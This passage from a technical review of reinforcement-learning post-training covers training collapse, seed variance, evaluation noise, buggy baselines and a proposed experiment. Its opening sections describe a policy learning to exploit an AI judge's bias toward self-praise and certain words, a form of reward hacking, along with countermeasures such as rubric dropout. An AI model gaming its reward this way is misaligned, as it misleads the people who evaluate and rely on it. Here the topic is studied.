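GRPO turns such a bias into a consistent training signal. Suppose a group has eight equally good answers, and the judge adds 0.5 to the scores of the four that contain self-praise. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.25, so the advantages are +1 with self-praise and −1 without it. If other prompts produce the same pattern, every update pushes the model toward self-praise. A judge with only random errors also creates advantages of about this size, but their signs vary, so they largely cancel over many prompts.

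The reward curve can therefore rise smoothly and the gradient can be less noisy while training moves the policy in the wrong direction. This happens when only some answers get a bonus, because training can then make those answers more common. A fixed bonus for every answer would cancel out, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this by adding bonuses of 0.5 for known features, such as certain words, a particular format or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the biased reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The policy began to exploit the bias between steps 68 and 478, depending on the setting. In the other two settings, it did not do so during the run, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature.

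The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature. On an instruction-following dataset, it started exploiting certain words at step 116 but self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, the rewarded words were slightly more common in good answers, while self-praise was more common in poor ones. A short test could easily miss a bias like the one toward self-praise.

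A separate benchmark may not reveal it either. On a strict instruction-following test, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a bonus. But on Arena-Hard the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5, perhaps because the language model judging that test had a similar bias.

Random errors also do harm. In experiments where a model rewarded its own answers, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that more reward errors lowered the best performance and eventually caused a collapse. At a fixed error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from right ones, so the direction of a judge's errors matters. On science questions in Mahmoud's test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit for 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld it for 4.4%.

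*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) similarly found that judges with nearly equal overall accuracy made different kinds of errors. Its tests used a single document, so the ranking of judges may not apply elsewhere. Using several judges can reduce the biases specific to each one, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that the biases they share remain. It also warns that discarding answers on which judges disagree could remove cases where one judge correctly flagged a safety problem.

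Yang's team made the reward less predictable with rubric dropout, which leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same subset for every answer in a group. A policy can then no longer gain reward from the same easily exploited criterion at every step. If three criteria are nearly the same and each is dropped independently 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one remains. A second version therefore drops similar criteria together, which lowers that chance to 70%.

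Dropout raised the stronger judge's score late in training by up to 7 points on science and 3 on medicine, although one setting at 1.7 billion parameters did not improve. For the 8-billion-parameter policy on science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without it. The noisier reward therefore gave better results under the same optimiser, but it only slowed the exploitation.

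Yang and colleagues used the stronger judge only every 20 steps because it cost at least 20 times as much per token. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the program measures how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's peak score in all four main runs. The gap measures how fully the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so it can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

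## What evidence would show that a more stable method is needed?

A steady reward curve is weak evidence of stability, because a biased judge can keep rewards steady while the answers get worse. A single collapse also doesn't show that a new algorithm is needed. The statement that current models need a more stable method combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would prove it | What falls short |
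|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned current methods sometimes collapse | Lasting falls in independently measured quality, over repeated runs of a correct program | One failure at settings that nobody would choose |
| A new algorithm prevents collapse better than tuning, higher precision or a better reward model | Fewer collapses than each of these remedies achieves with the same budget | Fewer collapses than a baseline that nobody tried to repair |
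| The resulting model is better than one trained without reinforcement learning at equal cost | Higher quality according to people or a separate judge, counting the compute for tuning and failed runs | A long run that doesn't collapse |

A training collapse does not by itself show that a new algorithm is needed. Training collapsed in the VeXact runs, but the team fixed this by replacing the inference engine and kept the algorithm. Haque's small models trained without collapsing, but most of them hardly improved.

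The time lost to collapsed runs also limits how much extra time a remedy is worth. If 30% of runs collapse independently and engineers notice only at the end, they need 1/0.7, or about 1.43, runs on average to get one good model. S2T-RLHF took 1.8 times as long per step as ordinary RLHF, so at that collapse rate, repeating the failed runs would take less time. But repeating runs works only if the failures are random. When GSPO became unstable on Llama 4 Scout, restarting the run did not help.

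### How many runs are enough?

If each run collapses independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all finish cleanly is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest collapse rate that $n$ clean runs fail to rule out at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs | Highest collapse rate compatible with no collapses | Chance of seeing at least one collapse if the true rate is 30% |
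|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 51% |
| 3 | 63% | 66% |
| 9 | 28% | 96% |
| 30 | 10% | over 99.9% |

Three runs without a collapse don't rule out a method that collapses more often than it succeeds. A team needs nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse if the method collapses in 30% of runs. JustRL (He et al.) reports no collapse in two long runs, but even if these count as repeats of one experiment, they can't rule out a collapse rate of 78%.

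Showing that one method collapses less often than another takes more runs. If the new method made no difference and three of six runs collapsed, all three collapses would still be in the three baseline runs one time in 20. Detecting a drop in the collapse rate from 30% to 5%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 35 runs of each method.

Eight runs of each method are enough to detect the difference if the baseline collapses 80% of the time and the new method 10%. A team can therefore save a lot of compute by testing under harsh conditions, such as a high learning rate, that make collapse more frequent. But these conditions may cause failures that wouldn't occur in normal training. Short runs can't replace long ones, since Khatri's baseline became unstable only after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

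For differences in quality, the number of runs depends on how much the score varies between training runs. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the true gain is $\Delta$, each method needs about

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs for an 80% chance of finding the gain at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 5 points, for example, each method needs 16 runs for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

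*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, using the same three random seeds. On six mathematics tests, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points at 7 billion. Scores for each method varied by only about half a point between seeds, so three runs are enough to show a two-point gain in that set-up. Three runs could easily miss an occasional collapse, however.

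### Gains that disappeared on repetition

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to reason in Greek, then ran the same fine-tuning recipe on three seeds. Accuracy differed enough between those runs to overturn five conclusions already in the paper's draft. Confirming the largest effect in the study, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. But the model reasoned in Greek on every seed, and its average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

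Other studies also find that a method can change one measurement reliably and another only by chance. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tests a version of GRPO that gives more credit to unusual correct solutions. In the main experiment, which used one seed, the new method solved 8.6% of AIME problems on a single attempt, against 7.6% for GRPO, but on the other two seeds it trailed GRPO by 0.1 and 0.5 points. It led on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, in the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

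*QLPO* (2026) reports a method that made a 7-billion-parameter model's answers 27% shorter than GRPO did, on average over three seeds. Accuracy was 69.0% with the new method and 68.7% with GRPO, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. The shorter answers are a real benefit, but these results do not show that the method improves accuracy.

Repeated runs are useful only if they differ. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the training program failed to pass the random seed to the part that orders the data, so the supposedly separate runs of DPO and similar methods were byte-identical. At 0.5 billion parameters, five of six algorithms seemed to have no variation. After the fix, DPO's accuracy on school arithmetic had a standard deviation of 0.61 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.01 at 3 billion. The larger figure reflects scores of 16.45% and 12.43% on different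 seeds, so it is a rough estimate. An engineer can catch this fault by checking that two seeds produce different weights after a few updates.

Testing adds noise even when the weights are fixed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested published reasoning models with the same software and the best sampling settings for each. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% over ten runs on AIME 2024. The standard deviation was 4.8 points, partly because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Running the same model on different hardware could change a score by up to 8 points.

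Other teams had trained this model further with reinforcement learning, but most of the resulting models showed no significant gain. The Open-RS project had reported improvements of 10% to 15%, but its three models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024. DeepScaleR was the exception, as it scored 37.0% and improved significantly on several tests.

Hochlehnert's team compares some of the gains with how much single evaluations vary, which makes real gains harder to see because the average of ten evaluations is about three times more precise than a single one. STILL-3, another of the retrained models, scored 34.7%. Its lead of 6.0 points is about 2.6 times the standard error from evaluation noise, but that still isn't strong evidence, because the team compared many models on six tests and STILL-3 led by only 1.7 points on AIME 2025.

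These repeats also used one trained copy of each model, so they can't show how a second training run would turn out or how often training collapses. They don't rule out improving the distilled model with reinforcement learning, either. JustRL later started from the same model and, in its own team's tests, raised the AIME 2024 score from 29.9% to 52.6%, far more than evaluation noise could explain.

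The problem is older than language models. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite several researchers, including Agarwal and colleagues (2021), who found that reinforcement learning is sensitive to random seeds. They also cite warnings, including one from Henderson and colleagues (2018), that unreliable evaluations mislead a field.

A method can also be more stable without being better on average. *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (2026) tests models that write by filling in hidden tokens instead of working from left to right. Over five seeds, its method had similar average accuracy to the strongest rival, but its scores varied less on every task. Variation across seeds is the right kind of evidence for a claim about stability, but five seeds are few for comparing it, because on any one task the standard deviations must differ by a factor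 of about 3.1 to reach significance. The consistent pattern across tasks makes the claim more convincing.

### When the baseline is at fault

Running more seeds doesn't correct for a programming error in the baseline. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two such errors in widely used training software. Engineers often divide a large batch into small pieces and add up the gradients. With one memory-saving option in the DeepSpeed library, only the gradient from the first piece reached the optimiser. The other error gave every piece the same weight, even when some contained far fewer tokens than others.

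Together the errors lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after SFT from 54.0 to 48.3. An independent program gave a score of 53.8, close to the corrected program's result. The faulty runs still finished and produced plausible models, so the team found the errors only by comparing different programs.

The weak SFT scores had made newer "mixed-policy" methods look good. These methods combine a teacher's written solutions with reinforcement learning in one stage, and they run in software without the DeepSpeed error. With SFT corrected, SFT followed by GRPO averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best published mixed-policy method. SRFT still led on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9.

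On Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary sequence scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5. Some of that gap may come from the prompt format, because the paper that reported the best mixed result used a simpler prompt. Limozin and colleagues trained their own pipeline with three seeds but ran the rival methods once or took their published scores. The gaps are large enough that this probably doesn't change the methods' ranking on mathematics.

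Poor tuning had a similar effect to the software errors. SRFT's SFT baseline used a tenth of the learning rate used in the other papers. When Limozin's team switched to the other papers' learning rate, batch size and schedule, the baseline improved by 5.5 points and SRFT's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The same study helps answer whether reinforcement learning is worthwhile at all. After correct SFT, GRPO added 4.8 points on the Qwen model and 9.8 on Llama. Running 50 GRPO steps instead of 500 kept most of the Qwen gain. But GRPO used extra compute on top of SFT, and these results don't show what more supervised training would have achieved with that compute.

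To compare methods fairly, a team has to tune them equally. Spangher and colleagues did this by trying 27 combinations of settings for every algorithm on each task. This is a good model, but choosing the best of 27 runs also selects for luck. If all 27 combinations were equally good, the best would still score about two standard deviations above their average. A new method with 27 trials would appear to beat a baseline with one trial even if the two were the same. After choosing the settings, the team should run them again on new seeds and report only those results.

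### A test that separates the explanations

The main experiment needs four versions of training:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A well-tuned critic-free method, such as GRPO or RLOO, with existing corrections for mismatch | Whether current practice collapses |
| The same program with the new method added | Whether the new method helps |
| The baseline with an exact inference engine, which removes the mismatch | Whether better numerical agreement would be enough |
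| DPO, distillation or more SFT, whichever does best in tuning | Whether reinforcement learning is worth its cost |

The baseline should include corrections such as truncated importance sampling, because the VeXact team found that a tuned combination of existing corrections came close to the exact engine. A new method that beats only an uncorrected baseline may be no better than those corrections.

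Each version then needs to run with a checker, a learned reward model and an AI judge. Shen's team couldn't fully separate the effect of the reward's source from the effect of the task, because some of their tasks had no checker. If researchers use mathematics problems with known answers, they can train on the same problems with all three rewards and measure true accuracy each time. If training collapses only with the reward model, the task can't be the reason.

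A comparison on mathematics alone would leave out most of what people want from RLHF, so the team should repeat it on chat prompts, using the reward model and the AI judge in training. People, or a judge not used in training, should assess the results. The team could also use a checker here by giving instructions that a program can verify, such as word limits.

The experiment should cover a dense model of about 1 billion parameters, one of about 8 billion and a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B would suit the last role because several teams have already seen training collapse on it. The number of GPUs needed grows quickly with model size. The VeXact experiments used eight H100 GPUs for GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 64 for REINFORCE on the mixture-of-experts model.

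Four versions, three rewards and three models make 36 combinations, so nine runs of each would take 324 runs. A team could start with three runs of each, or 108 in total, and add more where the versions seem to differ. Before starting, it should write down the rule for adding runs, and it should test the difference on the new runs alone. Otherwise, it will tend to collect more data where chance has produced a gap.

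Several other decisions have to come before the first run:

- **The budget.** Every version gets the same number of GPU-hours for tuning, and the same total for training. Generating answers, running the judge and repeating failed runs all count. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range tested, the team extends the range for every version.
- **The definition of collapse.** One option is a loss of at least half the gain in held-out quality, with no recovery within 200 steps. A rule based on the training reward would miss over-optimisation.
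- **The treatment of failed runs.** Collapsed runs stay in the results. The team reports both the last checkpoint and the one it would have chosen to release, using a selection rule that doesn't look at the final test.
- **The size of the final test.** With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. Reliably detecting a difference of 5 points between two methods takes about 1,600 prompts for each.

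The team could also fit scaling curves to the runs with a checker, but it should treat ceilings within Khatri's margin of 0.02 as equal.

### Results that would count against a new method

The experiment is only useful if some results would change the minds of people who favour a new algorithm.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The tuned baseline rarely collapses in runs of normal length | Poor tuning caused the earlier failures |
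| The exact engine prevents as many collapses as the new method | Numerical mismatch is the problem, and engineers can fix it directly |
| Training fails with the reward model or AI judge but not with the checker, on the same problems | The reward needs improving |
| The new method prevents collapse, but DPO, distillation or SFT gives equal quality at the same cost | This use doesn't need reinforcement learning |
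| The new method helps only on the smallest model | It fixes a problem specific to small models |

The third result needs a follow-up with a better reward model. Wang's team at NVIDIA found that a larger reward model made their stabilising measures unnecessary. If the new method with the old reward model performed as well as the old method with the better reward model, an engineer could choose whichever was cheaper.

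The case for a new algorithm would be strongest if training with the current method still collapsed when the inference and training engines' arithmetic matched exactly, but training with the new method didn't. Stale samples could produce this result, because they come from older weights even when the arithmetic matches. Copying new weights into the inference engine more often would also reduce staleness, but it can leave GPUs idle. A method that stayed stable with samples from many versions back could therefore save time even if it produced no better model. To show this, the team would have to compare how many hours each method takes to reach the same quality, as judged independently.

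### Cheaper tests for a small laboratory

A laboratory with a few GPUs can't run all 36 combinations, but it can test parts of the argument. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports a cost of about $705 for its entire comparison, at $3 per GPU-hour.

Retesting existing checkpoints takes the least compute because it needs no training. In *What Broke & Why*, a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500. Repeating an old comparison with more prompts and a different judge may show that the reported difference was not real.

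A harsh test on a small model is the cheapest way to study collapse. In the experiments by Li, Zhou and Lan, a 0.6-billion-parameter model with stale weights collapsed within 40 steps. Eight runs each of the baseline and the new method under such conditions could reveal a large difference in how well they resist collapse. The team should use the same seeds and prompt order for both methods, as *The Illusion of Diversity* did with its seeds, because pairing can remove some of the noise. If the new method resists collapse no better than the baseline under these conditions, a larger experiment is hard to justify.

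A laboratory that can do only one long run can't estimate how often runs collapse. But if it logs the probabilities from both the training and inference engines, it can still learn whether to investigate the mismatch between them or the reward and learning rate when performance declines.

Given Najafi and Fyshe's results, a small team should also run a control that spends the same number of GPU-hours on further SFT with good answers.

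Laboratories can also combine their results if they use the same code, model and settings and publish every run, including the failures. If three laboratories each contributed three runs without a collapse, the highest collapse rate compatible with the results would fall from 63% for one laboratory's runs to 28% for all nine.
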